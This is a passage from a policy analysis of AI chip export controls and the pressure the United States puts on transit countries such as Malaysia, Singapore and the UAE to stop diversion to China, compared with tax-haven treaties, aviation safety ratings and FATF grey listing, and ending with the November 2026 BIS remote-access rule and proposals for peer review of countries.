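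A general decline in the cooperative havens could have produced the same pattern. Johannesen and Zucman tested this by looking at deposits between banks, which have nothing to do with personal tax evasion, and found that the treaties had no effect on them.

The target of 12 treaties was part of the problem. Almost a third of the treaties that havens signed in 2009 were with other havens, which helped them reach 12 but did nothing for the countries losing tax. The treaties were also weak, because a government could ask only about a named taxpayer it already had good reason to suspect. The United States made 894 such requests from 2006 to 2010, although one Swiss bank had admitted to having more than 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts.

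Peer review did not correct this. By November 2011 the OECD's reviewers had judged 68% of the new treaties compliant and 13% non-compliant, and had yet to review the rest. They were checking whether havens had properly drafted and applied an agreed standard, but the standard allowed most evasion to continue. A review of chip controls could fail in the same way if it counted the export permits a country issued.

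Johannesen and Zucman concluded that one agreement covering all havens at once would work better than separate treaties, as Elsayyad and Konrad had argued on theoretical grounds. The Common Reporting Standard, which the OECD and G20 launched in 2014, came much closer to such an agreement. Under it, tax authorities automatically send each other information on accounts held by foreigners, without first having to suspect a particular taxpayer.

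In *Cross border tax evasion after the common reporting standard*, Casi, Spengel and Stage (2020) found that the standard reduced deposits in havens by 11.5%. This is close to the earlier 11% but means something different, because the new standard created about 4,000 exchange relationships and so left far fewer havens to move deposits to. Casi and colleagues compared deposits in havens with deposits elsewhere from 2014 to 2017, so the result covers only the first few years.

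The United States did not join the standard, and Casi and colleagues found that it became an attractive place for deposits from abroad. US law requires foreign banks to report their American customers, but the United States gives other governments much less information in return. When dozens of small havens join an agreement, money can therefore move to a powerful country that stays outside it.

Rented chips left a similar gap. As long as Chinese companies could lawfully rent chips in American data centres, pressure on Malaysia to question the customers of its data centres would have been partly wasted.

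Despite the gap, automatic exchange seems to have achieved much more than the treaties of 2009. The EU Tax Observatory's January 2026 review, *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency?*, reports that automatic exchange has significantly reduced cross-border evasion and may have closed up to 70% of Denmark's offshore tax gap, although many countries still face workarounds. Denmark has an unusually capable tax authority, so other countries may have gained less.

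Deposits are easier to move than servers. A bank can transfer any sum in a day, so tax evasion resembles the earlier route model with unlimited capacity. Chip displacement could be slower and less complete, but nobody has measured it this well.

### Airlines from a downgraded country

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, audits how well governments supervise aviation safety. Its auditors check whether a country has adequate laws, enough qualified inspectors and a sound way of licensing airlines. ICAO publishes the results and puts a red flag on any country with a "significant safety concern".

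The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assesses each country itself against ICAO's standards and gives it one of two ratings. Airlines from a Category 1 country can expand in the American market. If the FAA moves a country to Category 2, its airlines can keep their existing flights to the United States but cannot add new ones, and American airlines cannot sell seats on those carriers' flights as their own. The FAA is rating the government, so these limits apply even to a safe airline if its regulator falls short.

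The FAA downgraded Mexico's air safety rating in May 2021. American experts then helped the Mexican aviation authority fix the faults, and Mexico amended its aviation law in 2023. The FAA restored the top rating that September, after almost 28 months. During the downgrade, Mexican airlines could not add routes between Mexico and the United States, their most important foreign market, but their American competitors could. Mexico had already been downgraded once before, in 2010, largely because of a shortage of inspectors, and had regained the top rating after only four months.

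Thailand's case suggests that the size of the market at stake matters. ICAO gave Thailand a red flag in June 2015, after an audit led Japan and South Korea to block new flights by Thai airlines. Thailand created a new regulator and required its international airlines to recertify, and ICAO removed the flag in October 2017. The FAA downgraded Thailand in December 2015, a few weeks after Thai Airways ended its last route to the United States, and Thailand did not regain the FAA's top rating until April 2025.

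A comparison of two countries can't prove that the penalty caused the difference, and the FAA may have found different faults in each. But the pattern is what one would expect if governments hurry when their companies are losing business. The penalty also causes little disruption, because it stops airlines from expanding without cancelling flights that passengers have already booked. Supplier states could do something similar by refusing new chip licences while letting existing data centres keep operating.

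Aviation is an easier case than chip controls in one respect, because Mexico's own passengers are safer if its inspectors do their job. The FAA was pressing the Mexican government to do something it already had reason to do. A transit country gets no such benefit from stopping chips bound for China.

### The diversion list of 2007

The United States once proposed a list much like the one chip controls might need. In February 2007 the Bureau of Industry and Security announced in *Country Group C* (2007) that it was considering a category for "Destinations of Diversion Concern". The criteria included a large volume of transit trade, inadequate export controls, a demonstrated inability to stop diversion, and a government that was unwilling or unable to help the United States intercept goods. Another criterion was that the government was not directly involved in the diversion, so the list was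 meant for lax countries rather than complicit ones. Exporters to a listed country could expect to need more licences, wait longer for them and get fewer approved.

The notice named no country, but the United Arab Emirates was the obvious candidate. The Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had run much of his nuclear smuggling network through Dubai. The Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control's *Comments on the U.S. Commerce Department's Proposed Country Group C* (2007) supported such a list and cited more than two decades of diversion through the Emirates.

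The Emirates responded within weeks. On 12 March, the day public comments closed, their economy minister said the government was approving an export-control law written with the US Commerce Department. According to Inside Trade's *UAE Develops Export Control Law In Joint Effort With U.S* (2007), she was "very confident" that the law would keep her country out of Group C. The Export Law Blog quotes a press report that, after the Emirati cabinet approved a draft, the US official in charge of the proposal told colleagues the Emirates would not be listed. The law passed on 30 August.

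Work on the law had begun long before the threat. At a workshop that September, one of the law's drafters told American officials that the process had started about three years earlier, when the Emirates set up a national committee of some 20 institutions. The U.S. Embassy Abu Dhabi's *Successful US* (2007) records that he also named as influences American training workshops and a 2004 United Nations resolution (1540) that required every country to control exports useful for weapons of mass destruction. He may have preferred not to tell his guests that they had forced his government to act, but the threat cannot have started a process that was already under way. It probably made the cabinet act sooner, and the minister's remark shows that she had the list in mind.

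What followed suggests that the United States gave up its leverage too early:

- In September 2007 the Emirati officials asked fairly basic questions about how to run a licensing system, and seemed shocked by how many licences the United States issues.
- In February 2008, according to the U.S. Embassy Abu Dhabi, the government said it was enforcing the law but also amending it to make it easier to enforce.
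- That year the U.S. State Department (2008) told the Emirates that their lists of controlled goods did not fully cover those of the four international export-control groups.
- In April 2008 an Iranian business leader in Dubai said the law had "virtually had no effect", in a *New York Times* report quoted in Export Law Blog's *Business as Usual in the UAE* (2008).
- The committee in charge of the law first met in May 2009, more than 20 months after the law passed, according to a cable from the U.S. State Department (2009).

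At a later U.S. House hearing, the complaint was that the United Arab Emirates had still not issued regulations or created an enforcement agency.

The Congressional Research Service's *The United Arab Emirates (UAE)* (2021) reports that UAE authorities used the law to shut down 40 foreign and local firms allegedly involved in exporting sensitive goods to Iran and elsewhere. However, closing firms is easier than running a licensing system, and the owners could open new firms.

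The United States never put any country in Group C. In 2010 Congress required the president to designate destinations of diversion concern, but he could avoid imposing the licence requirement on a country by, for example, offering it technical help. In testimony that July, the US government's audit office still named the Emirates, Malaysia and Singapore as the main places through which Iran illegally obtained American goods. Singapore had had an export-control law for years, and the Emirates had modelled their own on it.

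By 2026 the Emirates had moved to the other end of the scale. In July, BIS removed them from two restrictive country groups and made more goods eligible for export there without individual licences, according to Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026). Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) notes that access to AI chips remains limited to approved companies. BIS suggested that an American export-control officer in the country and close cooperation with its authorities reduce the risk of diversion. But the rule also cites Emirati help against Iran, as Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE* reports. When one country decides the ratings alone, outsiders cannot tell how much of an upgrade reflects better enforcement.

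### Malaysia's law of 2010

Malaysia had the same problem as the Emirates. A factory near Kuala Lumpur had made centrifuge parts for Khan's network, which became public in 2004. According to the trade ministry (MITI) in *Strategic Trade Act 2010* (2010), the cabinet decided in October 2005 that the country needed a comprehensive export-control law, and did so because of the United Nations resolution. The decision came 16 months before the United States proposed Group C, so that threat did not prompt it either.

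Four years later there was still no law. In November 2009 an American envoy warned Malaysian officials that their country risked becoming the "new Dubai" for illicit traders, according to the U.S. Embassy Kuala Lumpur's *Malaysia* (2009). He also offered training and argued that export controls had not made Hong Kong or Singapore less competitive. In January 2010 a senior Malaysian diplomat would not give the embassy a date for the bill and said the legal review could "take some time".

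Malaysia then moved very quickly. The cabinet approved the bill on 26 March and the lower house passed it on 5 April, a week before the prime minister was due in Washington for a nuclear security summit. *Malaysia Finally Adopts National Export Controls* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) suggests that he did not want to arrive empty-handed. The timing supports this but does not prove it.

| | Emirates | Malaysia |
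|---|---|---|
| Work on a law began | About 2004 | October 2005 |
| Event just before approval | US proposal for a diversion list, February 2007 | Summit in Washington, April 2010 |
| Law passed | August 2007 | April–May 2010 |
| Time from first steps to passage | About 3 years | About 4½ years |

In the two American cables from Kuala Lumpur, the United States applies pressure through warnings, offers of training and information about suspect companies, but does not threaten to restrict trade. Officials may have been blunter in other meetings. In both countries, though, a long process ended quickly once the government wanted to have something to show Washington by a particular date.

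The Malaysian law was thorough. It covered transit, transhipment and brokering as well as exports, and set a minimum fine of 30 million ringgit for companies in cases where someone died. It also required exporters to give 30 days' notice before exporting any unlisted item that they had reason to believe would help a weapons programme. In 2025, 15 years after passing the law mainly to please a foreign government, Malaysia used that clause to require permits for exports of American AI chips.

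### Trade with Russia after 2022

The export controls imposed on Russia after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022 tested transit countries on a much larger scale. Western exports of sanctioned goods to Russia fell sharply, while exports of the same goods to some of its neighbours rose. *The Eurasian Roundabout* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2023) examined trade through Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan product by product, and found that exports to these countries rose more for sanctioned goods than for other goods. Ordinary growth in demand can't easily explain that difference.

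The same method would work less well for AI servers, which have no shared customs code of their own. It also cannot show how many of the goods reached Russia without entering the transit country, as when a truck declared for Kyrgyzstan stops in Russia.

In December 2023, a US executive order allowed the Treasury to cut foreign banks off from the American financial system if they handled payments for Russia's military industry, even when no American was involved. Such penalties are called secondary sanctions. Banks in Turkey, China and the United Arab Emirates soon began to delay or refuse payments from Russia. Turkey's exports to Russia were about a third lower in the first quarter of 2024 than a year earlier, and China's were about 16% lower in March.

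These totals include cars and clothes, so they show how cautious the banks had become rather than what happened to controlled components. The effect also faded as traders found smaller banks and intermediaries willing to take the risk, and China's exports to Russia for the whole of 2024 were slightly higher than in 2023. Even so, the banks reacted within weeks, much faster than any documented response by banks to a grey listing. Unlike FATF, the Treasury could cut off a bank's access to the dollar.

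## The record of AI chip diversion and of pressure on transit countries

The United States has lost track of very large numbers of AI chips, and some of the worst failures happened outside the transit countries. These chips should be easier to track than the ordinary components that reached Russia through its neighbours, because so few factories make them.

### Chips made for a hidden customer

The largest known failure happened in Taiwan, at the start of the supply chain. Since 2020, American rules had barred TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei, the Chinese company behind the Ascend AI processors. In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart, found a chip made by TSMC inside one of these processors. TSMC had made matching chips for Sophgo, a Chinese design company, and stopped supplying the company. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei.

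Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wrote in March 2025 that government officials said TSMC had made more than two million such chips for front companies. Each Huawei Ascend 910C uses two of them, so two million would be enough for about a million processors, before any losses in packaging.

Better customs work in Malaysia would not have prevented this. Taiwan is hardly a lax country, and TSMC had strong reasons to obey the rules, but it apparently did not know who its real customer was.

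In January 2025, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* added checks for foundries and packaging companies. A foundry must now presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless it can show otherwise, for example because the designer is on an approved list. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that in November 2026 BIS narrowed the ways to overcome that presumption, depending on where the designer or its parent company is headquartered. A government can check a handful of foundries far more easily than thousands of resellers, so this part of the problem may not need many countries to cooperate.

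### Servers under false papers

Once a chip is inside a server, many more people can divert it. In March 2026, US prosecutors in New York charged three people connected with the American server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, over servers sent to China through a company in Southeast Asia. The prosecutors say that company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that at least $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025. The $2.5 billion covers all the servers the company bought, so the amount that reached China may be much smaller.

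The prosecutors also allege that the group set up dummy servers to show inspectors after the real ones had gone. If that is right, faking a data centre may be cheaper than it sounds. The dummies would fool an inspector who only counts boxes, but probably not one who asks to see the servers run a program.

Smaller cases involved the same region. In August 2025 the United States charged two Chinese nationals with shipping tens of millions of dollars' worth of AI chips from a California company to China through freight companies in Malaysia and Singapore, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). The newspaper also published a report that Taiwan suspects smugglers of sending Nvidia chips to China through Japan. Japan itself restricts exports of chipmaking equipment, so a supplier state can also be a transit country.

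### Renting instead of smuggling

A Chinese company may be able to train a model by renting chips abroad instead of smuggling them. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in June 2025 that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, loaded the data onto about 300 rented Nvidia servers, and trained a model there. Malaysia looked into reports of this kind and found no evidence of illicit trade in advanced chips, which is unsurprising because such rentals were lawful at the time.

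Malaysia's data centres have a total capacity of about 1.4 gigawatts, and people in the industry estimate that about half of it serves the Chinese market (Teoh, *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, 2026). Not all of this capacity runs AI chips. But a server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts, so even a tenth of the half serving China, or 70 megawatts, could power about 7,000 servers, not counting the power needed for cooling. Those servers would hold about 56,000 chips, which is on the scale of the purchases in the Super Micro case.

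Malaysian rules do not require data centres to disclose who their users are. Nvidia itself asks its cloud partners for some information about customers and limits Chinese business to 49% of the services they offer, although it earns more when those partners buy more chips.

The US House of Representatives tried to close this gap before BIS did. In January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act by a large majority (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*). The bill would bring remote use of controlled chips under export law.

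### How many chips get through

The best-known estimate comes from a 2025 paper by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank. They estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because they worked from reported cases, and nobody knows what share of cases is reported.

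Other figures come from adding up sales. Using sales contracts, company filings and interviews, the *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that Chinese buyers had obtained at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips in the three months after Washington tightened its controls that spring. In November 2026, a headline alongside The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported more than $7 billion in Nvidia chip sales to China linked to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company.

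The table converts these amounts into chips at $30,000 to $50,000 each. The lower price is from the earlier smuggling example, and the higher is close to the value per chip in a Malaysian seizure of October 2026, if each server held eight chips.

| Figure | What it covers | Number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | All smuggling into China in 2024 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand, central estimate 140,000 |
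| *Financial Times*, at least $1 billion | Three months of 2025 | 20,000–33,000 |
| US prosecutors, $2.5 billion | Everything one company bought in 2024 and 2025 | 50,000–83,000 |
| US prosecutors, at least $510 million | The part that reached China in a few weeks of 2025 | 10,000–17,000 |
| The Information, more than $7 billion | Sales linked to one person, over several years | 140,000–233,000 |

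These figures can't be added together, because some of them may count the same chips. Some have also been tested more thoroughly than others. A grand jury has seen evidence for the prosecutors' figures, though a trial jury has to apply a much higher standard of proof. A total based on contracts may include orders the seller never delivered.

If the largest single figure is even roughly right, one network moved about as many chips as Grunewald and Fist's central estimate for a whole year. Their estimate might then be too low, or a few large buyers may account for most of the trade, which would make enforcement easier. None of the figures separates the period before Malaysia introduced export permits from the period after, so they don't show whether the permits reduced the trade.

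### Malaysia's permits and seizures

In July 2025, after US pressure and allegations of smuggling, Malaysia began requiring a permit to export, tranship or send through its territory any high-performance AI chip of American origin. It still requires no licence to import one. A company can therefore bring in servers without telling the trade ministry, which then has no list of what should still be in the country.

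The first large seizure came 11 months later, on 5 June 2026, when customs officers at Kuala Lumpur's main airport found 72 servers declared as "computer components". On 15 October they found another 30 at the same airport, declared as electric components (Fortune, *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips*, 2026).

| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | 72 | 30 |
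| Value | RM52.9 million, about $12.9 million | About RM50 million, or $12.2 million |
| Value per server | About $180,000 | About $410,000 |
| Place | Airport free trade zone | Airport free trade zone |
| Intended destination | Another Asian country | Another Asian country |

The October servers were worth more than twice as much each, so they probably held newer chips or more of them. In both cases a Malaysian firm had arranged the shipment, and investigators called the firm in to help with their inquiries.

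Customs officials believe that one syndicate was behind five attempts, including the one in June. The smugglers therefore seem to have returned to the same part of the same airport within about four months of losing nearly $13 million of goods. They may have thought that the June seizure was bad luck, or that every other route cost more. The route model would predict a move to another country if smugglers could switch cheaply, but a single seizure was not enough to cause one.

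By FATF's two tests, Malaysia has improved its technical compliance and has some evidence of effectiveness. The seizures are real results, and the goods were only passing through, so Malaysia had little reason of its own to stop them. But if each server held eight chips, the two seizures total 816 chips, or about 0.6% of Grunewald and Fist's central estimate for 2024. The seizures and the estimate cover different years, and Malaysia's own interception rate would be higher because many chips take other routes. Still, 0.6% is in the same range as the share of illicit money that governments intercept.

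### Singapore's fraud cases

In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. *Nvidia chips case* (Chua, 2026) reports that Singapore charged four companies in July 2026 and that the authorities had by then seized S$56 million (roughly US$44 million) in assets. Investigators found that Dell and Super Micro had supplied the servers to companies in Singapore, which then sent them to Malaysia. *Nvidia chips fraud* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that on 13 November a fifth person faced 41 charges over 917 servers.

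That is nine times as many servers as Malaysian customs seized in 2026. The difference is probably due to method, since an airport officer catches one shipment at a time, while a financial investigator who obtains a company's invoices can see every server it bought.

The accused are charged with false representation, meaning they allegedly lied to obtain the servers. Singapore can bring such a case without enforcing an American export rule, which may be easier to defend for a government worried about its relations with China. But the supplier must have been deceived. If the supplier knew where the servers were going, or took care not to ask, there may be no fraud to prosecute.

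### The Megaspeed inquiry

Megaspeed bought large numbers of Nvidia chips to rent out computing power. American officials suspect it of passing some of the chips to China. Its Malaysian arm, Speedmatrix, rents space in data centres in Malaysia. The case involves at least three governments, each of which described a different part of it in November 2026.

On 10 November Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said Speedmatrix was not under investigation because there was no credible evidence and no foreign authority had made a formal request. Two days later the Singapore authorities said they had "received limited information or assistance" from US authorities in a 2025 inquiry into several companies, including Megaspeed. On 13 November Malaysia's trade ministry denied having cleared anyone and said it was checking with customs whether chips had left the country. Prime Minister Anwar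 Ibrahim said neither Singapore nor the United States had formally asked for help.

If these statements are accurate, Singapore had spent a year or more investigating a company with a large operation in a neighbouring country, apparently without making a formal request to that country. The United States wanted the inquiry to succeed but had given Singapore little help. Only Singapore's side of the complaint is public, and the American authorities may have had good reasons, such as protecting sources or a case of their own. But the makers' sales records, Singapore's invoices and Malaysia's customs files each cover one leg of the journey, so an investigator with only one of them can't show that a chip was diverted.

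The United States put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist on 23 November. The next day Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said his country's inquiry would continue, according to The News International's *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation* (2026). Megaspeed has announced an audit of its inventory to account for all its restricted chips, as Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports, but an outside inspection would be more convincing.

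### The American rule of November 2026

On 16 November the US government released the rule that Malaysia had been bracing for, and it took effect on 19 November. The BIS announcement (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is unusual for an export rule.

Its first main part concerns rented compute. Under *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows that the centre will provide a significant amount of computing power to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS decides applications case by case. A data centre that starts serving such customers later also needs a licence, even if it bought its chips lawfully. Data centres that already serve them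 have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

BIS sets the limit at 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). For the H100, the conversion is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

That is about 95 servers, which would cost about $23 million at $30,000 a chip and draw roughly one megawatt. About 330 of Nvidia's later B200 chips, each rated at about 36,000, would reach the limit.

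A company below the limit can train modest models and serve customers, but it cannot carry out the largest training runs. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. At the same efficiency, 760 chips would need five months for that run and more than 12 years for one 30 times larger.

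A Chinese customer could also rent just under the limit in several places. The rule counts "linked" data centres together if a network lets them share work as one. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to assess whether the sites would count as linked, and whether to separate the compute that serves these customers. Separate sites are adequate for answering users' questions, though poor for training one large model, because training requires the chips to exchange data constantly.

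The recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies are exempt. Enforcing that exemption requires finding out what a customer is running as well as who it is, and the same chips can switch from ranking videos to training a language model within a day.

BIS also wrote the rule to cover exports, re-exports and transfers to overseas data centres. A sale of chips to a data centre in Virginia is none of these, so the rule does not seem to stop a Chinese company from renting them there. That would leave a gap like the one in the tax standard that the United States never joined. There is also some legal risk, because BIS now makes claims about the status of past rentals that Morrison Foerster calls contestable, which is unsurprising given the bureau's 2009 and 2014 opinions.

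The second main part singles out Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil as having "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any of these countries or transfer them within one, and the Secretary of Commerce can add more countries. Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt from the licence requirement if the suppliers file reports. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these reports as monthly.

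The exemption protects the largest lawful buyers and greatly reduces the rule's economic cost to the United States. However, a Malaysian company has to wait for a licence while an American competitor in Malaysia does not. This difference may give the Malaysian government a stronger reason to cooperate, since its own firms bear the burden, but it may equally convince Malaysians that the rule's purpose is commercial.

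BIS also threatens countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule. It says it will watch for them and consider restrictions on their exports to the United States, new licence requirements for chips, a lower status in the American export-control system, and blacklisting or temporary export bans for the people and companies involved. These measures go far beyond anything that follows automatically from a FATF grey listing. Restrictions on exports to the United States would also hurt industries unrelated to chips, whose owners might then press their government to act.

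### A list without assessments

Like the grey list, the five-country list restricts a country's trade because of how that country enforces the rules. It is even closer to the diversion list that BIS proposed in 2007 and never used. But a government on the five-country list has much less information to act on than one on the grey list. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that the rule gives no country-by-country account of the evidence. The rule also does not indicate how much of the problem better enforcement of the existing rules could have solved.

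| | FATF grey list | US rule of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Member countries, by consensus | The US government |
| Published assessment of each country | Yes, with grades | No |
| Warning before listing | Usually a year to fix the faults | None formally given, although Malaysia expected new controls |
| What the country has to do | An agreed action plan with deadlines | No plan for each country |
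| First consequence | Banks and other governments decide for themselves | Suppliers need a licence immediately |
| Way off the list | Completed plan, visit by experts, decision by members | The rule's summary provides for adding countries and mentions no procedure for removing them |

BIS can amend its rule and is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. It eased its treatment of the Emirates in July 2026, so a country's status can improve. But Malaysia has no list of steps that would improve its own. On 18 November its government was still asking Washington to clarify the restrictions, and planned to notify 117 approved data-centre projects once it had official word of the requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026).

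This weakens the incentive to improve. Suppose stricter inspections would cost a country $50 million a year and the licence requirement costs it $500 million a year. If inspections were certain to end the requirement, they would be worth paying for. But if the government thinks there is only a 5% chance that they will, the expected benefit is $25 million a year, and it is better off doing nothing. The threat of further penalties still gives a listed country some reason to improve, but the United States has not published what counts as tolerating evasion either.

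The secrecy may be partly deliberate, because publishing detailed evidence about a smuggling route would reveal to smugglers which parts of it the authorities had discovered. FATF faces the same difficulty with criminal cases but still publishes its evaluations, usually without the operational details.

### What investors did before the rule

Investors began to pull back from Malaysian data centres before the rule existed. By 13 November YTL Power, a Malaysian utility whose data-centre business is one of Nvidia's cloud partners, had lost RM5.5 billion, an eighth of its market value, in a week. Bankers told Teoh that about half of all financing deals for planned data centres in the country had stalled, and that they expected delays of up to six months while everyone waited for Washington to decide.

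In the chip trade, a US probe may resemble a grey listing, with lenders applying the pressure themselves. One investment banker said that "the moment the US launches a probe on you, no lender will touch you". Morse attributes this behaviour to banks, but Case-Ruchala and Nance had trouble finding it.

But reports that week also drew attention to everyone who did business with Megaspeed. Investors in YTL were trying to work out how much of its capacity Megaspeed rented, because losing a large tenant would hurt YTL. The fall in YTL's shares is therefore weak evidence about how markets respond when a country is listed.

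The stalled loans are better evidence, since they affected projects across the industry, but the lenders were worried mainly about supply. The same banker said that a data centre without chips has no compute to offer. A bank could refuse a loan for that reason alone, without caring about FATF, regulators or its own reputation. If supply risk is what stalled the loans, a supplier state may be able to create financial pressure just by making future deliveries uncertain, and to do so much faster than FATF can.

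Data centres accounted for RM95.8 billion of approved investment in the first half of 2026, or 43.9% of the national total, compared with RM1.25 billion in all of 2021. *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) gives RM123.5 billion for data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months. If both figures use the same definition, investment fell from an average of RM47.9 billion a quarter in the first half to RM27.7 billion in the third quarter. Investment may therefore have been slowing before the scandal, which is another reason not to blame the whole decline on American pressure.

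### How the governments replied

The order of events matters for judging what the rule achieved.

| Date in 2026 | Malaysia | Singapore and the United States |
|---|---|---|
| 10 November | Minister says Megaspeed's local arm is not under investigation | |
| 12 November | Considers a law to monitor data centres and their chips | Singapore complains of limited American help |
| 13 November | Says it is checking whether chips were re-exported | Singapore charges a fifth person in its fraud case |
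| 16 November | | United States releases the rule |
| 18 November | Tells data centres to comply and asks for clarification | |
| 19 November | Announces a review of re-exports under its own law | Rule takes effect |
| 23 November | | United States blacklists Megaspeed |
| 1 December | Asks for the names of chip importers | |

Malaysia changed its position most between 10 and 13 November, before the rule came out. AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) links the proposed law to renewed scrutiny of whether companies were using the country to evade American controls. The government also expected tougher rules, and that threat may have contributed, as a similar one seems to have done in the Emirates in 2007. Malaysia is still only considering the law, which is a long way from sending inspectors to data centres, and it took four and a half years to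 pass its last one.

Malaysia's review, announced on 19 November, will examine whether companies re-exported chips and, if so, whether they obeyed Malaysian law. *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026) reports that local authorities will carry out the review, and that data centres that want advanced American chips must also follow American rules. The government has thus kept its enforcement separate from that of the United States, as Singapore did with its fraud charges.

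On 1 December Johari told parliament that Malaysia could not enforce the new rules without proper records of who had bought the chips, and that it had asked the United States for the names of the companies importing them (The News International, *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list*, 2026). Malaysia appears to lack the means to enforce the rules, and this would be easy to remedy, because Nvidia and the server makers know who their direct customers are. However, Malaysia could have collected the names itself by requiring an import licence or making data centres report their users, and it chose not to during the years when the industry was growing fastest.

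Malaysia's interests also differ between re-exports and rentals. Smuggling chips through the airport earns it very little compared with the nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment it has attracted since 2021, so it has good reason to stop re-exports if they put that investment at risk. But renting compute to Chinese companies is a large part of the investment's purpose. Consistent with this, Anwar accepted the American rule for American firms on 1 December but rejected limits on investors from elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). Names and training might therefore strengthen controls on re-exports quite quickly but do much less about rentals.

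Singapore said it was reviewing the rule. China's commerce ministry warned on 17 November that it would take countermeasures if the United States acted unilaterally, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). A transit country may therefore face a penalty from either side, and American pressure will work only if the country fears the American penalty more. FATF rarely has this problem, because hardly any government openly defends money laundering.

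### When the supplier lowers the floor

The United States has also loosened its own controls. Until January 2026, BIS generally presumed that it would refuse a licence to sell advanced AI chips to China. That month, under *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it began deciding case by case for chips with limited memory bandwidth and a TPP below 21,000, a limit more than four times the 4,800 at which licensing begins. The change covers Nvidia's H200, which has the same processing performance as the H100 and more memory.

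The text in the Federal Register (2026) sets conditions on the sales. Shipments of a product to China and Macau cannot exceed half the amount shipped to customers in the United States. The seller must show that the exports will not take factory capacity from American buyers, and the Chinese buyer must screen its own users so that no forbidden party gets remote access. The law firm Pillsbury adds that an independent laboratory in the United States must test samples of the chips first.

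Even under the cap, Nvidia could lawfully sell China up to 500,000 H200s if American customers bought a million. That is more than three times Grunewald and Fist's central estimate of the number of AI chips smuggled there in 2024. Actual sales depend on how many licences BIS grants and on whether China lets its companies buy. But a single US decision could let more chips into China than Malaysian customs could stop in years of careful work.

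Licensed sales have advantages over smuggled ones. The American government knows who the buyer is, can set conditions and can stop approving licences. A lawful supply of H200s should also reduce what Chinese buyers will pay for smuggled ones, though not for more powerful chips. But allowing some sales to China makes it harder for the United States to persuade transit countries that chips there are a serious danger. Malaysia bears the burden of stopping unlicensed H200s, and may reasonably wonder what this achieves when the same chip can be sold to China under licence.

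The United States seems to have created another loophole by accident. In May 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the previous administration's worldwide licensing scheme, which left unclear whether suppliers still needed a licence to sell advanced chips to Chinese companies outside China. About a year later, it issued guidance saying that it would enforce that requirement, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*. Nobody has established how many chips suppliers shipped in the meantime, and the guidance did not require data centres to stop using them.

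## What a peer review of compute controls would need

The American rule of November 2026 treats five countries as diversion risks but does not specify how they can lose that status. Under a peer review, each country would know the standard in advance, see the evidence against it and have a plan that would end the penalty. Researchers have already proposed several ways to make access to chips depend on judging a whole country. Most of these researchers wanted to judge how well the country regulates AI, whereas a review of compute controls would judge how well it keeps track of chips.

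### Proposals to certify countries

In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an international organisation that would certify countries, rather than companies, as meeting agreed standards for overseeing civilian AI. They modelled it partly on FATF. Members would refuse imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. An import ban would hurt even a country that could get chips elsewhere, but customs officers would have to work out which goods had AI in their supply chain.

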